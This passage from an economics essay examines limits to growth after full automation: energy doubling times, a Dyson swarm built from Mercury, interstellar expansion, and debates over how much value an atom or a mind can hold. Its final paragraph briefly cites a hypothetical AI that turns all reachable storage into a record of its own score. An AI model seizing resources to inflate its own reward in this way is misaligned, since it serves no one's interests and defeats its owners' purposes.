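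| Yearly growth in energy use | Time until it equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | Time until it equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 460 years | 1,550 years |
| 30% | 35 years | 117 years |
| 100% | 13 years | 44 years |
| 250,000-fold | 9 months | 2.5 years |

The growth rate affects when growth reaches a limit much more than the size of the resource does. If the Sun were ten times as bright, an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit only three years and four months later. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the time until a limit as a constant divided by the growth rate. For the Sun's output the constant is about 31, so energy use that grew by 15 percent a year, compounded continuously, would reach the limit after about 204 years. They choose 15 percent because electricity use by AI has grown at roughly that pace over the past five years. Five years is a short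 record to extend over two centuries. They list reasons why growth might slow, including higher energy prices and more efficient chips, but even a much lower rate would only postpone the limit.

Even with fusion power, people couldn't avoid this by staying on Earth, because all the energy they use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the planet would reach the boiling point of water after a little over 14 doublings of energy use. By the same formula, it would warm by about 3°C after eight. Solar panels add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. If energy use keeps pace with output, an owner who wants unlimited computation therefore has to move into space within decades of fast growth, even with no interest in other planets.

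Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out how machines might capture most of the Sun's output by taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The project starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of their energy launches rock into space, where factories turn half of it into more collectors, which send back energy for more mining. Each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. They find that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, and that most of it would disappear in the last four.

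Over those 31 years, the collecting area would double about every seven months on average, which is faster than Binder's estimate for an economy with today's production methods but slower than the octopuses. Armstrong and Sandberg call this kind of work exploratory engineering. It examines whether a design is compatible with known physics, and is much less informative about when anyone could build it. But their figure shows that the 44 doublings might take only decades, even with a five-year delay in every cycle.

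### Beyond the Sun

Once machines use all of the Sun's energy, they need other stars to keep growing, and nothing can reach those faster than light. Suppose they spread outward in every direction at a constant speed. After t years the region they have reached is a sphere whose radius is proportional to t, so the matter inside it is proportional to t³. Each year adds an amount proportional to 3t², which makes the growth rate

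3t² ÷ t³ = 3/t.

After 150 years of expansion, growth is 2 percent a year, about the rate at which output per person grows in rich countries today. After 1,000 years it is 0.3 percent. Each doubling takes about 26 percent of the time the expansion has already lasted. If the region doubles between years 150 and 189, the next doubling takes about 49 years.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) use this cubic limit in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* to argue that economic growth can't stay exponential in the very long run, however hard people try. The limit assumes that matter is evenly spread. Stars are actually far apart and clustered into galaxies, so growth would come in bursts, but average growth could not stay above the cubic path for long.

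Faster travel would hardly change this. Two waves of settlement that start together and move at different constant speeds have the same growth rate, 3/t, although the faster one always holds more matter. A wave also moves more slowly than its spacecraft, because settlers need time to build the next probes. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) derives the wave's speed from the length of each trip and this building time. If probes travel 10 light-years at half the speed of light, each trip takes 20 years. If settlers then need another 20 years to build and launch new probes, the wave moves at a quarter of the speed of light.

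Expanding beyond the solar system therefore sustains growth for less time than one might expect. In Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation, an economy that grows by 15 percent a year must expand at the speed of light about 33 years after it has used up the Sun. At 3 percent growth, it reaches that point after about 320 years. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) finds that settling enough space for ordinary population growth of around 1 percent a year would also require expansion at the speed of light, between the years 2900 and 3400.

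An owner willing to wait could still gain far more resources from other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to launch small self-copying probes toward every galaxy reachable at 80 percent of the speed of light. At 99 percent, probes could eventually reach about 4 billion galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries the rest away too fast to reach. If the galaxies within reach are like ours, they contain about 10²¹ stars, enough for another 70 doublings. At 30 percent annual growth, those doublings would take 185 years, but even near the speed of light, the probes would take billions of years to reach all those galaxies.

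### Reasons it might not happen

Much of this depends on who could own the resources they reached. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, though since 2015 American law has let citizens keep resources they extract there. Without secure property rights, some owners would invest less because other people could take the results, while some might hurry to get there first. Armstrong and Sandberg mention an earlier model in which settlers use up resources as they go so that nobody behind them can catch up. Such a race could produce a lot of measured investment while wasting much of the resources the racers wanted.

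Distance also delays any return. A probe that travels at half the speed of light to a star 10 light-years away takes 20 years to arrive, and its first message takes another 10 to come back. In those 30 years, a fortune earning 30 percent a year at home would grow about 2,600-fold. Investors would therefore have little reason to send probes until returns in the solar system had fallen far, unless they wanted the distant stars for their own sake or feared losing them to someone else.

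War could destroy machines faster than their owners built them, or lead everyone to build more. Binder notes that an automated economy would need no workers to make weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so two limits on past wars would disappear. Making weapons adds to GDP, and using them to destroy other machines doesn't subtract from it. Measured GDP could therefore grow rapidly during a long war while the stock of useful capital shrank. Peace might not last across interstellar distances, since a government's orders would take 50 years to reach a settlement 50 light-years away.

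The lack of any sign of alien civilizations may be evidence against unbounded goals. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilizations in over 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Energy requirements can't explain why none did. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that sending a 10-kilogram probe at a tenth of the speed of light takes about 10¹⁵ joules, which humanity uses in about a minute. Either almost no civilization becomes able to expand, or those that do don't expand. If the explanation is that intelligent life is very rare, the lack of visitors isn't evidence about what intelligent beings would want.

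Space settlement might also add little to GDP, even on an enormous scale. GDP doesn't include land that nobody made. Launching probes would be a tiny part of a rich economy's spending, so nearly all the growth would have to come from what they built on arrival. Patel asked Trammell how to count a von Neumann probe, a machine that travels to other stars and copies itself there. As with an AI's electricity, the answer depends on whether accountants treat the probe as a person. If they did, Trammell suggested, the probe would choose between purchases such as a new probe and a ballet performance. It would nearly always choose the new probe, so GDP would grow as fast as the probes multiplied.

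If accountants didn't treat a self-replicating probe as a person, its contribution to GDP would depend on its owner back home. Settling more stars would add to GDP if the owner would pay for them, but would add almost nothing if the owner had lost interest, even if the probes kept multiplying. Trammell thinks wages could still make up a large share of income, as economists usually count it, with such probes around. Measured growth could then be slow while machines spread across the galaxy.

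### What to forecast, and what to measure

The even odds Trammell gave in August 2026 imply a median forecast that growth will peak at about ten times today's rate, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year.

The faster half of his forecast assumes that machines can make everything that matters, or good substitutes for it. In that case, he puts the middle half of his probability for peak growth between 10 times and a trillion times today's annual rate. The octopus comparison falls inside this range, at about ten million times. At a trillion times today's rate, GDP would double about every 11 days. He defines the peak as the fastest rate that lasts long enough for GDP to grow tenfold, which would take 68 days at the octopus rate and almost 13 years at 20 percent a year.

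If energy use grew with GDP, a tenfold rise in GDP would use up just over three of the 44 doublings that the Sun allows, so physics doesn't rule out very high peaks in the growth rate, though it does rule out long ones. Trammell also thinks that slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could first hold growth back for two or three decades. A century that included an industrial explosion might therefore have only a few years of extreme growth.

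He admits that he is better at "generating insights than at weighing and synthesizing them". His argument suggests that GDP growth is partly the wrong thing to forecast. He recommends tracking energy consumption to see how fast humanity is using up the matter and energy within its reach. He prefers to track people's welfare with an improved version of the measure he developed with Jones, which is based on interest rates and the value of a life. He allows that GDP growth might still be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing.

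Energy use avoids several of GDP's problems. It can be measured without prices, and the measurement doesn't depend on which goods an economy invented first. It would also capture the work of self-copying probes, even if no one counted them as consumers. But energy use falls when a chip does the same computation with half the electricity, even though the chip's owner has lost nothing. It also counts a joule the same whether it powers a hospital or a missile factory.

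World energy use grew by about 2.1 percent a year from 1964 to 2024. At that rate, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,400 years. If full automation led owners to double their energy use every year, the change would be obvious within a year or two, even if people's tastes kept GDP growth at 2 percent.

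## How much value a fixed amount of matter can hold

Economic growth could continue after machines had put all the matter within reach to use. GDP depends on what goods are worth to their buyers, and a good novel is worth more than a blank notebook made from the same amount of paper. Once the supply of matter grows only with the cube of time, faster growth has to come from getting more value out of each atom. Since at least 2009, economists and futurists have argued about how much value that could be.

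### Ten thousand years of doubling

*Limits To Growth* (Hanson 2009) starts from a world economy that doubles roughly every 15 years. In 10,000 years it would double about 667 times and grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nothing else of comparable size lies within a million light-years. With ten billion people alive today, that economy would be equivalent to 10²¹⁰ people at today's average living standard, or 10¹⁴⁰ people per atom in the galaxy. Slower growth only postpones the problem. If the economy doubled once a century for a million years, each atom would have to support about 10²⁹⁵⁰ people.

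An economy can grow by supporting more people or by making each person richer. Hanson thinks it is physically impossible to create 10¹⁴⁰ lives per atom that we would value like our own, even with quantum computers. That leaves individual living standards. By his definition, a person living at 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence could buy the bare necessities with a 10¹⁴⁰th of their income. He puts today's world average at about 20 times subsistence.

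To show how good such a life would have to be, he imagines offering a choice to someone who lives at subsistence. They can move up to today's average living standard for certain. Or they can roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the 10¹⁴⁰-fold living standard if every die shows a 1, but stay at subsistence otherwise. Suppose their utility is the square root of their consumption. The certain offer raises it from 1 to about 4.5. Winning with the dice would raise it to 10⁷⁰, so even a 1-in-10⁶⁹ chance of winning adds about 10 on average, and they choose the dice. If utility is the fourth root of consumption, they would still roll 34 dice. (Hanson says 35, but with 35 the certain offer is slightly better.)

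Hanson doesn't believe any human would make this choice, because no experience could be enjoyable enough to justify it. He concludes that living standards can't rise this far, and that within a million years economic growth must fall below the rate at which population could grow.

### A god in a simulation

Hanson was answering the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that economics is about value rather than matter. Caplan saw no reason why everyone couldn't be the emperor of an infinite simulated universe, though this is impossible in the real world. The simulation wouldn't need to be microscopically accurate, because hardly anyone would care. He thought growth of 1 or even 10 percent a year could continue forever inside simulations, as long as people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones. Hanson replied that being an emperor would be fun, "but not that fun". He argued that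 films and video games already provide much of what virtual reality could offer, and that sharper pictures and better stories would not make it astronomically more enjoyable.

Caplan responded on Econlib (2009) with a more extreme case, a universe containing only one person and a very good virtual-reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks of happens. If this person considers virtual reality a good substitute for the real thing, Caplan asked, why not say their living standard is infinitely higher than ours?

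Hanson answered by asking what someone would give up to play god in the simulation. Suppose a person with roughly our living standard could gamble half their income on a tiny chance of playing god, or live on half their income for most of their life in order to spend a tiny fraction of that life as a god. If playing god were infinitely valuable, they would accept either trade, however small the chance or the fraction. Hanson doubted that anyone would.

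One of Caplan's readers pointed out that even unlimited power might provide only limited utility. A god would presumably satisfy the most important wishes first, so each later wish would add less. If each were worth half as much as the one before, infinitely many wishes would together be worth only twice the first. Another reader thought the debate should be about the limited number of synapses in a brain rather than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

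Caplan's god wouldn't produce any measured growth either. Everything the god wants is free, so there are no spending shares to weight goods by in GDP. If the machine had to ration its computing power, the god's choices would reveal prices again, but then the supply of computation would limit what the god could have.

### The perfect year

Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument assuming slower growth. At 2 percent a year, the economy would be about 3×10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years, or about three of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he replies to readers who thought creativity might make this possible.

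He accepts that an economy of the required size is conceivable. Suppose someone discovers an experience so good that its market price is $10⁸⁵, about 10⁷¹ times what the whole world produces in a year. A single recorded purchase at that price would make the economy big enough. But a risk-neutral person who valued the experience this highly would accept almost certain death for a 1-in-10⁷¹ chance of having it. Even if one person for every atom in the galaxy took that gamble, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none of them would get the experience.

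Karnofsky then estimates an upper limit on the value of familiar human pleasures. He imagines that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produced that year, and reasons that it couldn't have been worth more because it was part of the year's total. In a "perfect year", every second is this good. A year has about 3×10⁷ seconds, so if every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, their experiences together would be worth about 3×10⁷⁷ times today's world economy. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150 years because he counts 3×10⁸ seconds in a year. The error makes little difference because an economy growing at 2 percent becomes ten times larger every 116 years.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom would have to be a person whose year was about 20 billion times better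 than a perfect one.

Karnofsky's limit on the best second concerns value rather than GDP. He assumes that 2 percent growth means 2 percent more each year of whatever makes today's output valuable, and he leaves the possibility that measured growth is less "real" than this for another debate. The limit is less firm if growth is measured by GDP, which leaves out most of what makes a moment good, such as the sight of a shooting star, which nobody pays for.

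### What refusing a gamble shows

*This Can Go On—Pt. 2* (Patel, 2022), a reply on the Progress Forum, applies Karnofsky's reasoning to more familiar cases. GDP per person is more than twice as high in the United States as in Greece. If that made an American life twice as valuable, a Greek should be willing to accept a 50% chance of death to move there. By the same reasoning, since Americans today produce about 50 times as much per person as the Roman Empire did, they should accept a 50-in-51 chance of death to avoid being sent back to it.

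Patel blames two assumptions. The first is that happiness rises in proportion to economic value. He guesses that his own life is about five times better than an average Roman's, not 50 times. The second is that people's willingness to risk death rises in proportion to happiness. Even if his life were five times better than a Roman peasant's, he thinks most people would rather live as the peasant than take a five-in-six chance of dying for a life like his. He thinks dying is very bad in itself, apart from ending a life that might have been good.

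Bounded utility can account for much of the gap in the Greek example. In the units used earlier for health spending, with a curvature θ of 2, the average American has a utility of 6 a year, and someone who consumes half as much has a utility of 5. Moving from the lower level to the higher one would justify a one-in-six risk of death, or one loaded chamber instead of three. Most Greeks would presumably refuse even that, perhaps because they like living in Greece. Karnofsky calls the assumption of risk neutrality "iffy". He notes that someone might spend a sum on an experience that could have saved a vast number of other people's lives, but still be unwilling to risk their own life for the experience.

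Hanson's gamble avoids both of Patel's objections, because nobody dies and utility rises less than in proportion to consumption. But the square-root and fourth-root utility functions both rise without limit, and the result depends almost entirely on choosing a function that does. The table shows how likely the 10¹⁴⁰-fold living standard has to be before someone at subsistence prefers the gamble to a certain twentyfold gain.

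| Curvature (θ) | Utility of consumption c | Lowest chance accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | √c | 1 in 3×10⁶⁹ |
| 0.75 | fourth root of c | 1 in 9×10³⁴ |
| 1 | log(c) | 1 in 108 |
| 1.5 | −1/√c | 78% |
| 2 | −1/c | 95% |

With a utility of −1/c, the certain offer raises utility from −1 to −0.05. An infinite living standard could raise it only to 0, so this person would refuse a chance at one if the odds were below 95 percent. Refusing would be reasonable even if they believed the prize was physically possible, because the first twentyfold increase provides nearly all the available utility.

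A person's refusal to roll 69 dice is therefore evidence about their utility, not about how much an economy can produce. A single refusal doesn't prove that utility is bounded, because someone with logarithmic utility would also refuse. That person could still accept the gamble if the prize were a living standard of at least 20 multiplied by itself 10⁶⁹ times. If people would refuse such odds for any prize, as Hanson believes, their utility must have a ceiling, but consumption could keep rising after utility had almost stopped rising.

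Hanson's living standard also differs from measured GDP per person. If his measure rises 10¹⁴⁰-fold, the necessities take a 10¹⁴⁰th of people's income. Real GDP can rise that much without any such fall in the share spent on necessities, because measured growth can be exponential even if new goods arrive slowly but steadily. In the earlier economy with one important invention every ten years, GDP would pass 10¹⁴⁰ times its starting level after about 6,600 years. People would have 660 more goods but would still spend 60 percent of their income on the same necessities. Neither the number of atoms nor the dice test rules out such growth in GDP.

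The value-per-atom argument is weak against 10,000 years of 2 percent growth in official statistics. That growth would require inventors to keep finding new goods that people would spend part of their budgets on, but it would not require experiences billions of times better than any so far. The argument is much stronger against the same growth in output valued at fixed prices, or in how good people's lives are.

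### How slow growth would have to be

Patel doesn't defend 2 percent growth for 8,200 years, which he thinks is probably impossible. In *This Can Go On—Pt. 1*, he instead proposes a "simmer scenario", in which growth slows to between 0.2 and 0.5 percent a year but continues for the 25,000 years it would take to reach the nearest other galaxy. The table repeats his calculation with 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy and adds a longer period. (Patel's own growth rates are somewhat lower. They match a total of about 10⁵⁷ atoms, which is Hanson's figure for the solar system.)

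| Matter needed to support one of today's world economies | Growth sustainable for 25,000 years | Growth sustainable for 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One atom | 0.65% a year | 0.16% a year |
| One human body (10²⁸ atoms) | 0.39% | 0.10% |
| All human bodies (10³⁸ atoms) | 0.30% | 0.07% |
| The whole Earth (10⁵⁰ atoms) | 0.18% | 0.05% |

In the last row, people never learn to get more value from an atom than they do now, and growth comes only from using the rest of the galaxy as productively as the Earth. In the first row, an atom holds 10⁵⁰ times as much value, but growth is less than four times as fast. Disagreements about the value of an atom therefore affect the growth rate much less than one might expect, and the length of the period matters more. Patel's 25,000 years is a generous assumption for growth, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and reaching its far side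 from the Earth would take at least about 60,000 years, even at the speed of light.

Sandberg and Manheim therefore use 100,000 years. They compare the value people might create in the galaxy with the value of all human production at today's level, discounted at 2 percent a year, and calculate the annual return. For their first estimate, they assume the galaxy's entire mass is turned into plutonium-239, at its 2007 price of $5.24 a milligram. The result is worth $1.5×10⁴⁹, which is a return of only 0.075 percent a year.

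Services might be worth more than plutonium, so the next calculation turns all the mass into 4×10⁴⁰ people, who are assumed to need no food, air or gravity. If each produces $1 million a year from the first day, the return is 0.08 percent. If each produces as much as the whole world does now, it is 0.1 percent. Even if each produces 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return is 0.3 percent, or about 0.5 percent if they reach that output within 60,000 years.

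None of these assumptions is a law of physics. Sandberg and Manheim choose values per person that seem absurdly generous and show that even these give low returns. Someone who thought a person could produce 10⁸⁶⁰ dollars of value a year could still get a 2 percent return. Sandberg and Manheim also measure output in 2020 dollars, which assumes that today's prices will still measure what things are worth in 100,000 years. Their calculations therefore limit measured GDP no more than Hanson's living standard does.

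These limits hardly matter in the decades after full automation. The calculation that rules out 10,000 years of 2 percent growth still allows about 175 years of growth at 30 percent a year, by which time the economy would have grown 10²⁰-fold, the potential in the last row of the table. The speed of light would end such growth sooner, because machines couldn't reach the galaxy's matter in time.

### Finite brains and finite values

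Patel doubts that people's intuitions about the value of an atom are reliable. An ancient Egyptian could have imagined farmers growing five times as much grain and scribes writing five times as many manuscripts, but would have been baffled to hear that people would one day produce 150 times as much. Most people would also greatly underestimate how much information a hydrogen atom can hold. *This Can Go On—Pt. 2* gives the theoretical limit as 4 million bits, a figure from earlier work by Sandberg.

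That limit is far beyond anything engineers know how to build. Sandberg and Manheim note that magnetic storage uses about a million atoms per bit and DNA can store a bit in 32, while a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atoms could in principle hold one bit per atom. If all the ordinary matter in the galaxy became such a diamond, it could store a number with about 3×10⁶⁶ digits. After 100,000 years of 2 percent growth, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size, a number with only 861 digits. So storage capacity doesn't limit growth directly. To derive a limit from it, Sandberg and Manheim have to consider how a mind assigns value.

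The argument starts from the idea that someone who picks one thing over another ranks it higher. A finite amount of matter has only a finite number of possible arrangements, so the best arrangement can be only a finite number of steps above the worst. Any finite list that someone can rank has a top, though Patel finds it strange that there could be a best possible thing. The list of possible new goods must also be finite, but it is so long that inventors are unlikely to reach the end.

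A ranking doesn't show how much better one thing is than another, so Sandberg and Manheim, like Hanson, use gambles to measure this. If someone prefers a 1 percent chance of A to the certainty of B, they value A more than 100 times as much as B, with both values measured from the same zero point. If they valued A infinitely, they would accept any chance of it, however small. So to show that value is finite, Sandberg and Manheim need to show that some chances are too small to matter.

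Their example is a man named Robert, who can have $1 for certain or a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. Suppose he chooses the gamble and wins. His bank statement shows the money, but bank statements can be wrong. His friends confirm it and the newspapers report it, and perhaps all this evidence together favors the money being real by 10⁵⁰ to 1. Given how unlikely he thought it was, he should still conclude that it almost certainly isn't. Sandberg and Manheim argue that it makes no sense to gamble on an outcome that he could never believe had happened. (If the bank statement would be enough to convince him, then he never really thought the odds were that low.)

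In "What Is the Upper Limit of Value?", David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue that the amount of evidence anyone could collect depends on the number of states the visible universe can be in, which they put at around e^(10¹²³). Any probability much smaller than 1 divided by that number is meaningless for making decisions, so nobody can have a reason to value one outcome more than roughly that many times as much as another. They apply similar reasoning to claims that some things are infinitely better than others. A galaxy's worth of matter could make at most 3×10⁴⁵ blueberries, so someone who would rather have one banana than any number of blueberries makes the same choices as someone who values a banana at slightly more than 3×10⁴⁵ blueberries.

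Sandberg and Manheim admit that current physics could be wrong in a way that allows infinite value. If current physics is right on this point, their argument is a good reason to think value is finite, but the ceiling it implies is too high to affect growth. Value growing by 2 percent a year would take about 5×10¹²⁴ years to reach that ceiling, and the last stars will have burned out long before then. Human utility probably has a much lower ceiling, set by how people's brains work rather than by how much information the universe can hold.

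### Minds designed to value more

If the limit comes from human brains, other minds might be able to value things more. Hanson mentions that someone might design creatures capable of much greater ecstasy. Karnofsky thinks that an economy producing many times the value of today's entire economy for every atom would probably require "fundamentally re-engineering something about the human experience". He doesn't expect the result to look like "Humans in human bodies having human kinds of fun and fulfillment".

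He also doubts that designing such minds would produce steady growth. People would first have to discover what makes experiences valuable and how to arrange matter to produce the most value. With that knowledge, they could probably get close to the limit quickly. He expects something more like a burst of growth followed by very little than 2 percent a year for thousands of years. An owner who wanted as many happy minds as possible would face the same limit, because the number of minds could not grow once all the matter was in use.

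It isn't obvious what it would mean for a mind to value things 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as we do. Sandberg and Manheim point out that multiplying all of someone's utilities by the same number doesn't change any of their choices. To change a mind's choices, a designer would have to change how it trades one thing for another, for example by giving it the square-root utility in Hanson's test.

Such a mind would give up a guaranteed twentyfold gain to bet on a roll of 69 dice. If as many of these minds as there are atoms in the galaxy took the bet, about ten would win and the rest would stay at subsistence, yet each would think it had chosen well. These minds would also tend to lose out to more cautious owners who follow the Kelly rule.

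As with self-copying probes, the effect on GDP would depend on whether statisticians counted these minds as people. If the minds were only property, owners with bounded utility who didn't care about increasing their number would soon stop paying for more, however intense the minds' experiences were.

People might also want to become such minds themselves, but they would have to decide with the values they have now. Someone with a utility of −1/c who lives at 20 times subsistence would want at least a 95 percent chance of success if a failed operation would leave them at subsistence, even if success felt infinitely good from the inside. One of Caplan's readers on Econlib made a similar point about a drug that gives infinite pleasure for a millisecond. Anyone who valued pleasure without limit should give up the rest of their life for it, but few people would.

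A gradual change might avoid that refusal. Someone could raise the ceiling on their enjoyment a little at a time, approve of each step, and end up with wants that their original self would find alien. There may be no step at which the person's values stop being human. But if the only aim is to maximize utility, there is no reason to stop while the result still resembles a life. Sandberg and Manheim describe the extreme case, an AI that uses all the storage within its reach to record the largest possible number as its own score. With the theoretical maximum of 10¹³⁴ bits in the galaxy, the score could have 3×10¹³³ digits. They doubt that any reasonable idea of value could consist only of storing an enormous number.
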